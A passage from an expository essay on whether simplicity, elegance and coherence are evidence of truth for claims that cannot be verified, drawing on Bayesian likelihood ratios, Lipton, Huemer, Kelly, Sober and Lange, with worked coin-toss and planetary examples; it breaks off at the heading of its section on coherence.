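# Elegance, simplicity and coherence as evidence for claims we cannot check

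## What makes a feature of a claim evidence that it is true

People often have to judge claims they cannot check. A juror may hear two forensic experts contradict each other, or a physicist may weigh a hypothesis about energies no accelerator can reach. People then tend to rely on whether the claim is simple or elegant, and whether it fits with other things they believe. Philosophers of science have long asked whether such features have anything to do with truth, and scientists disagree about this too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that physicists demand simplicity and rigidity in their principles before taking them seriously. It also quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who thought it "very rash" to use simplicity and elegance as a guide in biological research.

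Simple theories are pleasant to contemplate and easy to handle. In *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1998) calls that appeal transparent but finds it puzzling how simplicity can be a guide to truth. The same puzzle arises for elegance and coherence, and we can state it fairly exactly using probability theory.

### Three obstacles to checking

Verifying a claim means establishing it by test, by observation or by checking its steps one at a time. Some claims cannot be tested. In much of philosophy, for example, a philosopher describes an imaginary case and asks whether the person in it knows something or merely believes it, and no instrument can settle the answer. Claims about past events that left no trace cannot be tested either. Other claims could be tested, but not with the time or resources available. A patient who must choose a treatment this week cannot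 wait for a ten-year trial. Someone with the right skills could easily test still other claims, but the person who has to judge them lacks those skills.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined the case where someone cannot check a claim because they lack competence. His novice has to choose between two experts who disagree, and limits of time, cost or ability keep the novice from becoming an expert before deciding. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when its truth is out of the novice's reach and exoteric when it is within reach. A statement can change from esoteric to exoteric, so whether a claim can be checked depends on who is checking it and when. His example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone outdoors in Santa Fe on that day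 will be able to tell.

### Cues and likelihood ratios

A cue is a feature of a claim that a person can notice without checking whether the claim is true. Simplicity, a confident tone and a speaker's credentials are all cues. Whether a cue is evidence of truth depends on how often it appears among true claims and how often it appears among false ones. The first rate divided by the second is the cue's likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that, for a diagnostic test, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

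The ratio alone does not fix how far to believe a claim. That also depends on the prior probability, which is how probable the claim was before anyone took the cue into account. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects the two, most conveniently in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

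Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are true, and that 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones are elegant. (These figures are invented.) The claims then divide as follows.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Not elegant | 80 | 640 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An elegant claim is true with probability 120/280, or about 43%. The odds rule gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 3 give posterior odds of 3 to 4. Elegance more than doubles the probability that the claim is true, from 20%, but the claim is still more likely false than true. For a claim without elegance, the probability drops to 80/720, or about 11%.

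The prior matters a great deal. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were true and the two rates stayed the same, 12 true claims and 196 false ones would be elegant, so an elegant claim would have about a 6% probability of being true. Elegance would be as strong a cue as before, but most elegant claims would be false because nearly everything people propose in such a field is wrong.

If 60% of the false claims were elegant too, the likelihood ratio would be 1, the posterior would stay at 20%, and elegance would not be evidence of truth. Arguments from the history of science often go wrong here because they list elegant theories that turned out to be true, which shows only how common elegance is among true theories. Estimating how common it is among false ones requires a count of elegant theories that failed, which textbooks seldom include.

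Two features of a claim are not always stronger evidence than one. Suppose that three quarters of the elegant claims are easy to remember, whether they are true or false. Then 90 true claims and 120 false ones have both features, so the share that are true is again 43% (90/210). Goldman proved the corresponding result for expert opinion. If a second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second opinion adds no evidence. A reader who finds a theory simple, elegant and natural may therefore count three pieces of evidence when there is only one.

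### Simplicity, elegance and coherence

A feature of a claim is truth-conducive if it makes the claim more likely to be true, other things being equal. In everyday speech we confuse several features, so it helps to distinguish them before asking which are truth-conducive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes the simplicity of a theory from the simplicity of the world it describes. A theory has syntactic simplicity when its basic principles are few and concise. It has parsimony when it posits few kinds of things. Kepler's model of the planets was syntactically simpler than Copernicus's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, the change reduced the number of epicycles (circles upon circles in the planets' paths) and adjustable parameters, but not the number of objects in the sky. Materialists about the mind appeal to parsimony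 when they posit one kind of thing, the physical, where dualists posit two.

Keeping a theory's laws simple can require positing more things. When astronomers posited the unseen planet Neptune, they added a body to the solar system so that they could explain the disturbed orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. Neptune was one more thing rather than one more kind of thing, however, and most philosophers take parsimony to be about kinds. What counts as a new kind is also open to argument. For instance, it is not obvious whether a particle built from familiar parts in a new arrangement should count.

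Elegance is a broader idea than simplicity. The encyclopedia uses the word as another name for syntactic simplicity, but mathematicians and physicists usually also mean that much follows from little, without waste or brute force. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, one can do 99 additions, or one can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Both methods give 5,050, but only the pairing is elegant. There is some evidence that mathematicians distinguish elegance from simplicity in practice. O'Loughlin and McCallum's *The aesthetics of theory selection and the logics of art* describes a study in which Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein collected mathematicians' one-word judgments of proofs. The judgments that grouped together as aesthetic did not correlate with the word "simple".

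Consistency and coherence are properties of sets of claims. A set is consistent if it contains no contradiction. A witness's story is inconsistent if she says that she spent the whole evening at home and that she watched the fire from the bridge that evening. "Copper conducts electricity" and "Oslo is in Norway" are consistent, but neither makes the other more probable. Coherence requires the claims to support each other. If a detective finds a suspect's fingerprints on the safe, his blood on the broken window and the stolen cash in his flat, each finding makes the others less surprising.

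We may also favour a claim with any of these features for reasons that have nothing to do with its truth. Occam's razor is the maxim against positing more than necessary. In its epistemic version, it is rational to believe the simpler theory, and in its methodological version, it is rational to adopt it as a working theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two versions need different justifications, and that words such as "prefer" obscure the difference. A mechanic has good reason to check the fuse before taking the motor apart, because the simple hypothesis is the quickest to rule out, even if it is no more probable than the others. An engineer uses Newton's mechanics for a bridge knowing that Einstein's theory is more accurate. Such reasons hold even at a likelihood ratio of 1, so a record of simple theories proving useful does not by itself show that simple theories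 tend to be true.

### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

The philosopher Peter Lipton drew a related distinction for explanations. Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it would explain what they have observed. For example, an astronomer infers that a star is moving away because that would account for the reddening of its light. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, separated two meanings of "best". The likeliest explanation is the most probable one, and the loveliest is the one that would, if correct, provide the most understanding. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is likely but not lovely, since it is almost certainly true but provides very little understanding.

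Loveliness and likeliness can even conflict. David Walker (2008), who defends Lipton's general approach, grants in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science* that detail helps understanding but works against probability. "Something hit the window" is at least as probable as "a boy hit the window with a cricket ball", because the first is true whenever the second is. Yet the second better explains the broken glass.

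Lipton argues that scientists treat loveliness as a guide to likeliness. He lists scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity as features that plausibly contribute to loveliness. He admits that some of these are hard to define, because the same explanation may count as simple in one formulation and complex in another. He also saw that a critic could accept the list and still deny that scientists use loveliness to judge likeliness. Precise predictions, for instance, are improbable in advance, so by the ordinary rules of probability they strongly support a theory when they come true, without any appeal to understanding.

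One of his main examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who investigated childbed fever in a hospital with two maternity wards. Almost all the cases occurred in the first ward. Overcrowding and bad air over the district did not explain the difference, but infection did, because medical students went straight from autopsies to examine women in that ward only. Semmelweis did not have to rely on the loveliness of this explanation, as someone who could not test it would. He had the students disinfect their hands, and the women in the first ward stopped contracting the fever.

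Lipton raised two objections to his own view, which he named in later work. One, Hungerford's objection, is that loveliness is too subjective to guide inference. It is named after the novelist credited with the saying that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. If two people sort the same 1,000 claims differently into elegant and inelegant, their judgments are two separate cues, each with its own likelihood ratio. In Walker's account, Lipton replied that people's inferences vary anyway because they start from different evidence and background beliefs, so some variation in loveliness is to be expected. Walker finds this reply incomplete because it may describe how people reason but does not show that they should reason that way.

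Voltaire's objection, which recalls his mockery of the idea that ours is the best of all possible worlds, is that even if everyone agreed on which explanations are lovely, the likelihood ratio could still be 1 or lower. Lipton asks, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" His answer relies on David Hume's argument that nobody can justify any inference from past to future without assuming what they set out to prove. If Hume is right, the success of any other method of induction would be just as mysterious. Walker rightly objects that this changes the subject, because a person can trust induction in general and still want to know why loveliness in particular should indicate truth.

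### What could connect a cue with truth

To answer Voltaire's objection, we have to explain why the cue would be more common in true claims than in false ones. There are three main candidate explanations.

The world may be simple, and if so, a simple theory is more likely to fit it. O'Loughlin and McCallum quote the philosopher James McAllister on the long popularity of this view, which holds that a theory is close to the truth if it shares the aesthetic properties of the phenomena it describes. Philosophers have offered theological, metaphysical and statistical reasons for trusting simplicity, not all of which require the world to be simple.

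Another possibility is that people learned the cue from past successes. McAllister calls this aesthetic induction, in which scientists come to find beautiful the features of theories that have worked. Walker defends loveliness on similar grounds, arguing that scientists take their standard of good explanation from earlier theories that solved problems. If so, a scientist's taste reflects what has worked before, and it can be reliable only to the extent that new problems resemble old ones.

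The cue may also reflect how carefully someone made the claim. An author who has removed contradictions and unnecessary assumptions has probably been careful with the facts too. Goldman similarly argues that if one expert in a debate rebuts all the other's evidence, and the other never rebuts theirs, a listener who understands neither argument still has some reason to credit the first with more expertise. Speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

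It matters which of these connections holds, because they fail in different circumstances. Crick's warning is a doubt about whether biology is simple. A taste formed on old theories may mislead us in a field unlike the ones those theories described. And polish stops indicating care once it becomes easy to produce.

### The calibration problem

To find a cue's likelihood ratio, someone has to count how often it appears among true claims and among false ones. The count can include only claims that people have managed to check, but the cue is most useful for claims that nobody has checked.

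In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that philosophers have no useful way to calibrate their intuitions, meaning their immediate judgments about imaginary cases. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* describes his argument. When critics asked whether the mountains Galileo saw on the moon were artefacts of his telescope, Cummins held, the proper response was to point the telescope at objects of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced. Philosophers have no such known objects for testing intuition. They could test it against a finished theory of knowledge or justice, but once they had that theory they would no longer need the intuition. Cummins concluded that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed". On Irikefe's reading, the finished theory would itself be justified partly by its elegance and simplicity, so testing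 intuition against it would mean relying on two other unchecked cues.

Irikefe thinks Cummins set the standard too high. An optician relies on their own eyesight to test a patient's, and no one could calibrate vision if every instrument had to be certified by one already certified. A more modest procedure is to measure reliability where answers are available and extend the result to similar cases where they are not. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed this "extrapolative" calibration in *Intuition & Calibration* (2012). They thought philosophy had no good way to do it yet but might find one, whereas Irikefe argues that philosophy can already do it.

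The weak point of any extrapolation is the assumption that the ratio stays the same. In the example of the 1,000 claims, elegance had a ratio of 3. Suppose someone measured that ratio among checked claims and now applies it in a field without tests, where people drop inelegant false claims because they dislike them but keep elegant false ones because no test refutes them. Nobody could tell from within the field that the ratio had changed, but if half the false claims there are elegant and the other figures are unchanged, the ratio falls to 1.2 and an elegant claim has a 23% probability of being true, not 43%.

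How serious the problem is depends on why the claims can't be checked. If checking them all costs too much, someone can pay to check a random sample and count how often the cue appears among the true claims and the false ones. If the judge lacks the expertise to check them, the answers often become known later. Goldman's novice can record who predicted eclipses correctly, or whose repairs got the air conditioning running again, without learning any astronomy or engineering. If no one can test the claims, even a sample can't be checked and no answers will come later, so all evidence of how well the cue tracks truth has to come from other kinds of claims.

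## Simplicity as evidence

The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that "it is an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence of truth", where a priori means knowable without observation. If he is right, we can treat simplicity as evidence without first checking how often simple theories have turned out to be true. Other philosophers and statisticians have looked for support for using simplicity as evidence in the history of science, probability theory and the efficiency of inquiry.

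### Simplicity as an a priori principle

*Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes a version of Swinburne's thesis from his 1997 book. Swinburne holds there that the simplest theory is most probably true, but only among theories of equal scope that make the data equally probable and fit background knowledge equally well. By a simple theory he means, roughly, one with few laws of a mathematically simple kind.

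The case for the principle starts from the fact that infinitely many theories fit any set of data. Suppose an instrument reads 1, 2 and 3 on days 1, 2 and 3. The formula y = x, where x is the day and y is the reading, fits these readings and predicts 4 for day 4. The formula y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits them just as well and predicts 10. Nearly everyone expects 4, and this expectation seems to rest on simplicity alone. (Which formula counts as simpler can also depend on the language used to write it.) The philosopher Andrew Brenner, in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, suspects that a great many of our beliefs depend on simplicity in this way, and that without it we would have little reason to trust induction or believe in other minds.

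People need some way to choose among theories that fit the evidence, but this doesn't show that preferring simple ones leads to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it can be hard to distinguish an a priori defence of simplicity from no defence at all. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, the philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005) compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a thermometer with no mercury in it. A thermometer must respond to the temperature to indicate it, but someone who always picks the simplest theory will do so however complex the truth is.

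Probability theory supports a weak form of Occam's razor. Adding detail to a claim cannot make it more probable, so a detective who can explain a theft of silver by the butler alone has no reason to add the cook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this principle relatively uncontroversial. But it only justifies saying nothing about the cook. The rules of probability alone do not make "the butler took the silver and the cook did not help" more probable than "the butler took the silver and the cook helped". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly separates a "razor of silence", which leaves the extra claim out, from a "razor of denial", which rejects it as false. Scientists usually want to deny the existence of what they leave out. When physicists gave up the ether, the medium in which they had supposed light to travel, they concluded that it did not exist.

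Michael Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, reviews two arguments that simple theories have a higher prior probability. One relies on complexity having a lower limit but no upper limit. An astronomer cannot posit fewer than zero new planets, but can always posit one more. The probabilities of all the degrees of complexity must add up to 1, so they must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. Harold Jeffreys, an early Bayesian statistician, turned this into a formula that gives each law a prior probability of 2^−k, where k is the sum of the order and degree of its equation and the sizes of its coefficients. Karl Popper objected that every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so the family of parabolas cannot be less probable than the family of lines. Jeffreys's defenders can avoid this by requiring a parabola's squared term to have a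 nonzero coefficient. A more serious weakness is that the probabilities only have to shrink eventually, so someone could give 1% to the simplest theory, 2% to the next, 90% to the third and the remaining 7% to all the others without breaking any rule of probability.

The other argument is that there are more complex theories than simple ones. Suppose three simple theories and thirty complex ones could explain a phenomenon, and the truth is four times as likely to be complex as simple. If the theories within each group are equally probable, each simple theory has a probability of about 6.7% (a third of 20%) and each complex one about 2.7% (a thirtieth of 80%). The best single guess is then a simple theory, even though the truth is probably complex. So even if Crick is right that biology is complicated, a biologist may do well to try a simple hypothesis before any particular complex one. But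 believing the simple hypothesis would be a mistake, since in this example it is about 93% likely to be false.

### The success of science

We might instead learn from experience that simplicity indicates truth. In Huemer's formulation, science has been very successful at finding truths, and the best explanation is that its methods tend to lead to the truth. Preferring simple theories is one of those methods, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth.

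Critics call this circular. The argument requires us to know that science has found truths, not just theories that have predicted well so far. If we know this because truth is the simplest explanation of the good predictions, we have assumed what we set out to show. Brenner finds the same problem in inferring that simple theories will keep succeeding because they have succeeded so far. The hypothesis that they succeed until 2050 and fail afterwards fits the record perfectly, and he sees no reason to reject it except that it is less simple. Huemer leaves open whether the circularity defeats the argument. We might be able to defend one kind of simplicity by relying on another, for example, or a method could give us knowledge by being reliable, even if we cannot prove that it is.

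The track record of simple theories is also hard to interpret. Brenner points out that simple theories are easier to think of, so scientists have never formulated or tested most of the complex ones. He reports that even Swinburne doubts that simpler theories have predicted better. Parsimony alone did not decide the case for special relativity, though textbooks often cite the theory as a success for Occam's razor because it did without the ether. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Einstein's theory was also more unified than its rival, which physicists had repeatedly patched to fit the facts.

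The encyclopedia describes a cleaner test from biogeography, the study of where species live. In 1761 the French naturalist Buffon proposed that areas separated by natural barriers have distinct species, though there were known exceptions. Darwin and Wallace explained both the rule and its exceptions by migration and natural selection, with ocean currents, winds and floating ice occasionally carrying organisms across a barrier. Their opponents proposed vanished land bridges, and in the 1950s Léon Croizat proposed that the land itself had moved. These theories were less parsimonious and, on the evidence then available, not clearly better in other ways. Organisms do cross oceans, but geologists have since established that continents move too, so anyone who had denied continental movement on grounds of parsimony would have been wrong. Neither this case nor that of the ether is enough to determine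 a likelihood ratio.

Huemer adds that even if the record were excellent, we would not learn from it why simplicity works, so we could not tell whether it should also work in a field where it has no record.

### Why a flexible hypothesis gains less from the same data

Huemer finds the most promising explanation of why simplicity can be evidence in Bayesian probability theory. A hypothesis with more adjustable parameters, which are quantities it leaves open, can usually fit a wider range of outcomes. Since the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1, a wider range leaves less probability, on average, for the outcome that actually occurs.

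One hypothesis is that a coin is fair. Another is that it has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. If the coin is fair, the probability of a particular sequence of ten tosses containing five heads is (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. If the bias is unknown, the probability of that sequence is the average of p^5(1 − p)^5 over all values of p, the chance of heads. This average is 5!5!/11!, or 1/2,772. The sequence therefore favours the fair coin by a factor of 2,772/1,024, or about 2.7. We multiply the prior odds by this factor, just as we would by the likelihood ratio of a cue.

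| Heads in ten tosses | Probability if fair | Probability if bias unknown | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | Fair gains by 2.7 |
| 6 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,310 | Fair gains by 2.3 |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,320 | Fair gains by 1.3 |
| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/495 | Fair loses by 2.1 |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | Fair loses by 9.3 |

With five heads, a fair coin makes the sequence more probable than any biased coin does, so averaging over all the biases can only lower that probability. With nine heads, some biases make the sequence so much more probable that the average rises well above the fair coin's 1/1,024, and the data favour the more complex hypothesis by a factor of about 9.3. A simpler hypothesis therefore gains support only if the data turn out as it predicts, and even then the gain may be modest. Fifty heads in 100 tosses, for example, would favour the fair coin by a factor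 of only about 8.

In an everyday example from Huemer, someone's lamp and computer go off at the same moment. Either there was a power cut, or the bulb burned out and the computer crashed. If each breakdown could have happened at any minute of a four-hour evening, the chance that both happened in the same minute is 1 in 240, whereas a power cut would make them simultaneous. The power cut is both the simpler explanation and much better supported.

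Kelly objects that this argument's choice of priors already assumes a preference for simplicity. Suppose that a simple theory can be true in only one way and a complex theory in nine. If we give each theory a prior of 1/2, and divide the complex theory's share equally, each of its versions gets 1/18. When the data rule out all but one of those versions, the simple theory is nine times as probable as the survivor. If we instead give each of the ten possibilities a prior of 1/10, the same data leave the simple theory and the surviving version equally probable. We can't give equal priors to both the two theories and the ten possibilities, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to choose.

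The coin example shows how much depends on this choice. Exact fairness is one of infinitely many possible biases. Someone who spread their belief evenly over all of them would give exact fairness a probability of zero, and no number of tosses could raise that probability. We give it a large prior probability because we know how mints make coins and how coins behave. Huemer grants that if we compare specific versions of two theories, with all their parameters filled in, the simpler one's advantage comes from its prior probability, not from its fit with the data.

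### Predicting well and being true

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober avoided priors altogether. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), they drew on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike about how accurately a model will predict new data. To calculate Akaike's score, a statistician finds the parameter values that make the existing data most probable, takes the logarithm of that probability (the log-likelihood) and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters:

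score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

The subtraction corrects for overfitting. Measurements contain random errors, and a model with many parameters can fit the errors as closely as the real pattern. It then matches the old data very well but predicts new data badly.

For any sequence of ten coin tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis scores −6.93 under Akaike's criterion, with no penalty because it has no adjustable parameters. With five heads, the unknown-bias model fits best at a bias of one half, so it has the same log-likelihood but loses one point for its parameter and scores −7.93. With nine heads, it fits best at a bias of 0.9 and scores −4.25 after the same penalty, which beats the fair coin. The criterion agrees with the Bayesian calculation in both cases.

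However, a hypothesis can predict well without being true. Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 52%. The hypothesis that the coin is fair is then false, but it predicts better than an estimate from ten tosses, because it misses the real chance by only 2 percentage points, while the estimate will typically miss by about 16. Kelly writes that even if God handed us the true theory, it might have so many parameters that we would predict more accurately with an oversimplified one.

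Akaike's criterion remains an unreliable test of truth even with more data. If a coin is exactly fair, the criterion will still choose the unknown-bias model about one time in six, however long the run of tosses. The Bayesian information criterion subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size for each parameter, so its penalty grows with the data. Suppose that 1,000 tosses produce 530 heads. An adjustable bias improves the log-likelihood by 1.8, which exceeds Akaike's penalty of 1 but not the Bayesian penalty of about 3.5, so Akaike's criterion selects a biased coin and the Bayesian criterion selects a fair one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Forster and Sober see no conflict here, because Akaike's criterion may be best for predictive accuracy and the Bayesian one for probable truth. Akaike's result is little help to a person who wants to know whether an untestable claim is true,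 since there will be no new data to predict.

### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly's own justification makes no assumption about how simple the world is. Suppose a machine emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, and a scientist has to predict the total without knowing when the machine will stop. A scientist who follows Occam's razor gives the number that have appeared so far. Each new particle then forces at most one change of mind.

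Another scientist has seen two particles but answers "three", hoping to avoid a later retraction. If no third particle appears for a very long time, this scientist must eventually go back to "two" or risk never reaching the truth. A third particle may then appear and force a return to "three". This scientist would then have changed answers twice, while a follower of Occam's razor would have changed once. No strategy that eventually reaches the truth can avoid the changes that new particles force, but guessing more particles than have been seen risks an extra change. Kelly thinks that many scientific problems have this structure. Additional causes or terms in an equation can have effects too small to detect without enough data.

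He compares the razor to directions from a resident of a small town, who sends every lost driver to the same highway entrance. The resident doesn't know where any of them live, but drivers who ignore the advice usually have to turn back.

Kelly's result concerns the worst case, and he doesn't conclude that the simplest theory is true or even probable. A scientist with good reason to expect a third particle might sensibly risk an extra change of mind. The result also depends on hidden complexity eventually appearing in observations. If no future observation could bear on a claim, a person who accepts the complex theory will never have to retract it, so following Occam's razor doesn't reduce the number of changes of mind.

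### Unification in Copernicus and Ptolemy

People admire a simple theory partly because it connects facts that otherwise look unrelated, which counting parameters doesn't capture. The motions of the planets are an example. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn usually drift eastward against the stars when seen from Earth, but each one occasionally stops, moves backwards for weeks or months, and then resumes its course. This backward movement, called retrograde motion, always happens around the time the planet is opposite the Sun in the sky.

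On Copernicus's theory, an outer planet has to be opposite the Sun when it appears to move backwards. The Earth moves around the Sun faster than the outer planets do, and a planet appears to move backwards while the Earth overtakes it, when the Earth lies between the planet and the Sun. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves on an epicycle, a circle whose centre travels around the Earth, and the planet appears to move backwards when it is on the inner part of its epicycle. The epicycle could turn at any rate, so Ptolemy had to choose the rate for each outer planet so that it reached the inner part just when it was opposite the Sun.

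The philosopher Wayne Myrvold has given a Bayesian account of why such a connection counts in a theory's favour. In his sense, a theory unifies two phenomena to the extent that it makes one informative about the other. Suppose an astronomer knows where Mars is at the middle of its backward motion and has to say which of 36 equal sectors of the zodiac contains the Sun. Copernicus's theory makes it almost certain that the Sun is in the opposite sector. A version of Ptolemy's theory that leaves the timing open gives each sector a probability of 1/36. Finding the Sun in the opposite sector therefore shifts the odds towards Copernicus by a factor of about 36. If Jupiter and Saturn behave the same way, and nothing in the Ptolemaic theory links the planets' timings, the combined factor is about 36 × 36 × 36, or 46,656.

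Copernicus's theory need not make the position of Mars or the position of the Sun more probable when each is considered separately. Its whole advantage can come from the link between the two positions. *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, by the philosopher Marc Lange (2022), describes a similar argument by Sober about brightness. The outer planets are brightest when they are opposite the Sun, and Sober holds that this fact confirms Copernicus's simpler theory more strongly than Ptolemy's.

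A follower of Ptolemy could reply by adding a rule that all the outer planets' epicycles keep step with the Sun. The enlarged theory would predict the observations as well as Copernicus's does, but it would have a lower prior than the version that left the timing open, because the rule is only one of many he could have added. As with the coin, the choice between the two theories would then depend on their priors rather than on the data.

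### Parsimony as a local matter

These arguments depend on details of the case, and Sober thinks every good appeal to parsimony does too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that parsimony has no single justification, and that scientists are entitled to rely on it only when background assumptions about their subject make it reasonable. Those assumptions may have nothing in common across fields.

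In an example of Sober's that Lange discusses, two students hand in word-for-word identical essays. We infer that they worked together, which is a simpler explanation than their having written the same essay independently. The inference is strong because we know how many different essays they could have written. If the assignment had been a sum and both had answered 42, the match would be almost no evidence that they had worked together.

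Biologists rely on a similar assumption when they infer that birds descend from a single winged ancestor. Under this hypothesis wings evolved once, while under its rival they evolved many times. The inference is good if wings seldom evolve, but the number of changes would matter much less for a trait that is easily gained and lost. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise says that the justification for a plausible inference to a common cause usually depends on empirical assumptions.

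Huemer's example of the lamp and the computer also fits Sober's view. If the owner leaves both on, goes away for six months and returns to find both off, two separate breakdowns become the better explanation, even though a single power cut is still simpler. The bulb and the computer had six months to fail, whereas a power cut would have to be in progress when the owner returned. In some fields simplicity may even count against a hypothesis. Lange cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who observed that anthropologists and sociologists may find a very simple hypothesis implausible because it probably oversimplifies. The likelihood ratio of simplicity could be below 1 in such fields.

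Brenner doubts that background assumptions can replace a general principle. Biologists who explain shared traits by common descent reject stranger explanations, such as interference by extraterrestrials, and he thinks this is partly because those explanations are less simple. If so, a preference for simplicity is already part of the reason for accepting the assumptions that Sober relies on. Sober's point about practice still holds, because a biologist who wants to know how much weight parsimony deserves in a particular case has to find out, for example, how often wings evolve.

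### Does the justification carry over to philosophy?

Philosophers often appeal to parsimony in disputes that no experiment has settled. Huemer examined two of these disputes, one between physicalists (the materialists of the previous section) and dualists about the mind, and one between realists and nominalists about properties such as redness. Realists hold that redness exists in addition to the red things that have it, and nominalists deny this. Physicalists and nominalists posit less than their opponents, but Huemer concluded that none of the reasons for preferring parsimony in science apply in either dispute.

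Philosophy has no record of agreed successes comparable to that of science. The argument that relies on complexity having no upper limit requires a series of theories that posit more and more of the same thing. The French astronomer Le Verrier, for example, posited one new planet, Neptune, but could have posited two or three. Dualism does not belong to such a series, because physicalists and dualists mostly agree that mental and physical states both exist and disagree about how they are related.

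Counting theories does not help physicalists either. Huemer lists three theories that posit one basic kind of thing (physical, mental or neutral) and only one that posits two (dualism), so the less parsimonious side has fewer theories. But the count depends on how many kinds of thing are possible. If there were five, there would be five theories that posit one kind and ten that posit two. Huemer thinks any such grouping is too arbitrary to support a judgment of probability.

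Huemer thinks the Bayesian argument fails because physicalism is as flexible as dualism. If neuroscientists find that a certain brain state always accompanies pain, dualists can posit a law that connects the two, and physicalists can say that pain depends on that brain state or is identical to it. Both could have said the same about any other brain state. One objection is that physicalists take a greater risk, since their theory would be in trouble if some brain events had no physical cause. Huemer replies that physicalists could always posit an undiscovered physical cause. That reply is not decisive because, as he accepts, evidence can count against a theory without refuting it. His stronger reply is that scientists have not found complete physical causes for everything that happens in the brain, so physicalism does not yet have whatever support that discovery would give it.

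Brenner answers that nobody has a good argument for simplicity in science either. He argues that if we trust it there anyway, rejecting it in metaphysics is arbitrary unless we can point to a relevant difference. He also notes that Huemer considered only two disputes. Brenner's reply works well against someone who regards simplicity as a basic principle that needs no argument, but less well against Huemer, who does name a difference. Huemer says that scientists have data, and that the more flexible theory could also have fitted different data. The arguments Brenner examines in detail come from another critic, M. B. Willard, and do not include the Bayesian argument Huemer prefers.

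Lange accepts much of the Bayesian argument and claims that it applies to part of philosophy. Huemer and Sober considered only disputes about what exists, but philosophers also try to state the rules behind a practice, such as what makes something an explanation or a good reason. One of Lange's examples is W. V. Quine's proposal about beliefs that can end a series of demands for reasons, such as "bachelors are unmarried" and "there have been black dogs". On the traditional view, the first belief owes this power to the meanings of words and the second owes it to evidence. Quine held that both have it because they are so central to everything else we believe. Lange compares the traditional view to the claim that the two students wrote identical essays independently, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if two unrelated sources gave beliefs exactly the same power.

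He thinks simplicity counts for less when philosophers ask whether all scientific explanations work in the same way. Being explanatory is a much less specific feature than being able to end a demand for reasons, so it would be less surprising if several different things produced it. He also points out a gap in the Bayesian argument. The hypothesis that the students worked independently and happened to write the same essay makes the identical essays certain, so only its low prior probability can count against it. He therefore also appeals to experience. Scientists have often found a single explanation for similar effects in different systems. Einstein, for example, gave a single account of the currents that arise when a magnet moves past a conductor and when a conductor moves past a magnet.

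In Lange's examples, philosophers have noticed a similarity in how people reason and need to explain it. The examples are therefore more like the case of the essays than the dispute over redness. Lange argues more tentatively for using simplicity to settle disputes about what exists. He says that if simplicity guided philosophers in only one of these areas, our best account of a practice would often conflict with our best account of what exists, and we would have to revise practices that seem to work perfectly well.

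### What remains when there are no data

We have data that bear on many claims nobody can verify. Biologists cannot observe the ancestors of today's birds, but they can study the wings, skeletons and genes of the living birds. In such cases a simple hypothesis can gain support as the fair coin did. Someone judging the hypothesis can ask which findings would have counted against it and whether anyone has looked for them.

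Readers judging a simple formula should also ask how its author arrived at it. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 simple formulas, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting the data by luck. At least one will probably fit even if all are false. The published formula may have no adjustable parameters, but choosing it from so many others had much the same effect as adjusting one. A reader who sees only that formula will overestimate how much its fit supports it.

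For other claims, the rival theories predict exactly the same observations, so the data leave the odds between them unchanged. Akaike's criterion gives no guidance about which theory is true, and Kelly's strategy has no future changes of mind to avoid. Any preference must therefore come from the prior. A person may still prefer the simpler theory because they accept Swinburne's principle, because they think complex theories outnumber simple ones, or because simple theories have done well in a field that seems similar. These are reasons to start with higher odds on the simple theory, but its fit with the data adds no further support, because the complex theory fits just as well.

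## Coherence as evidence

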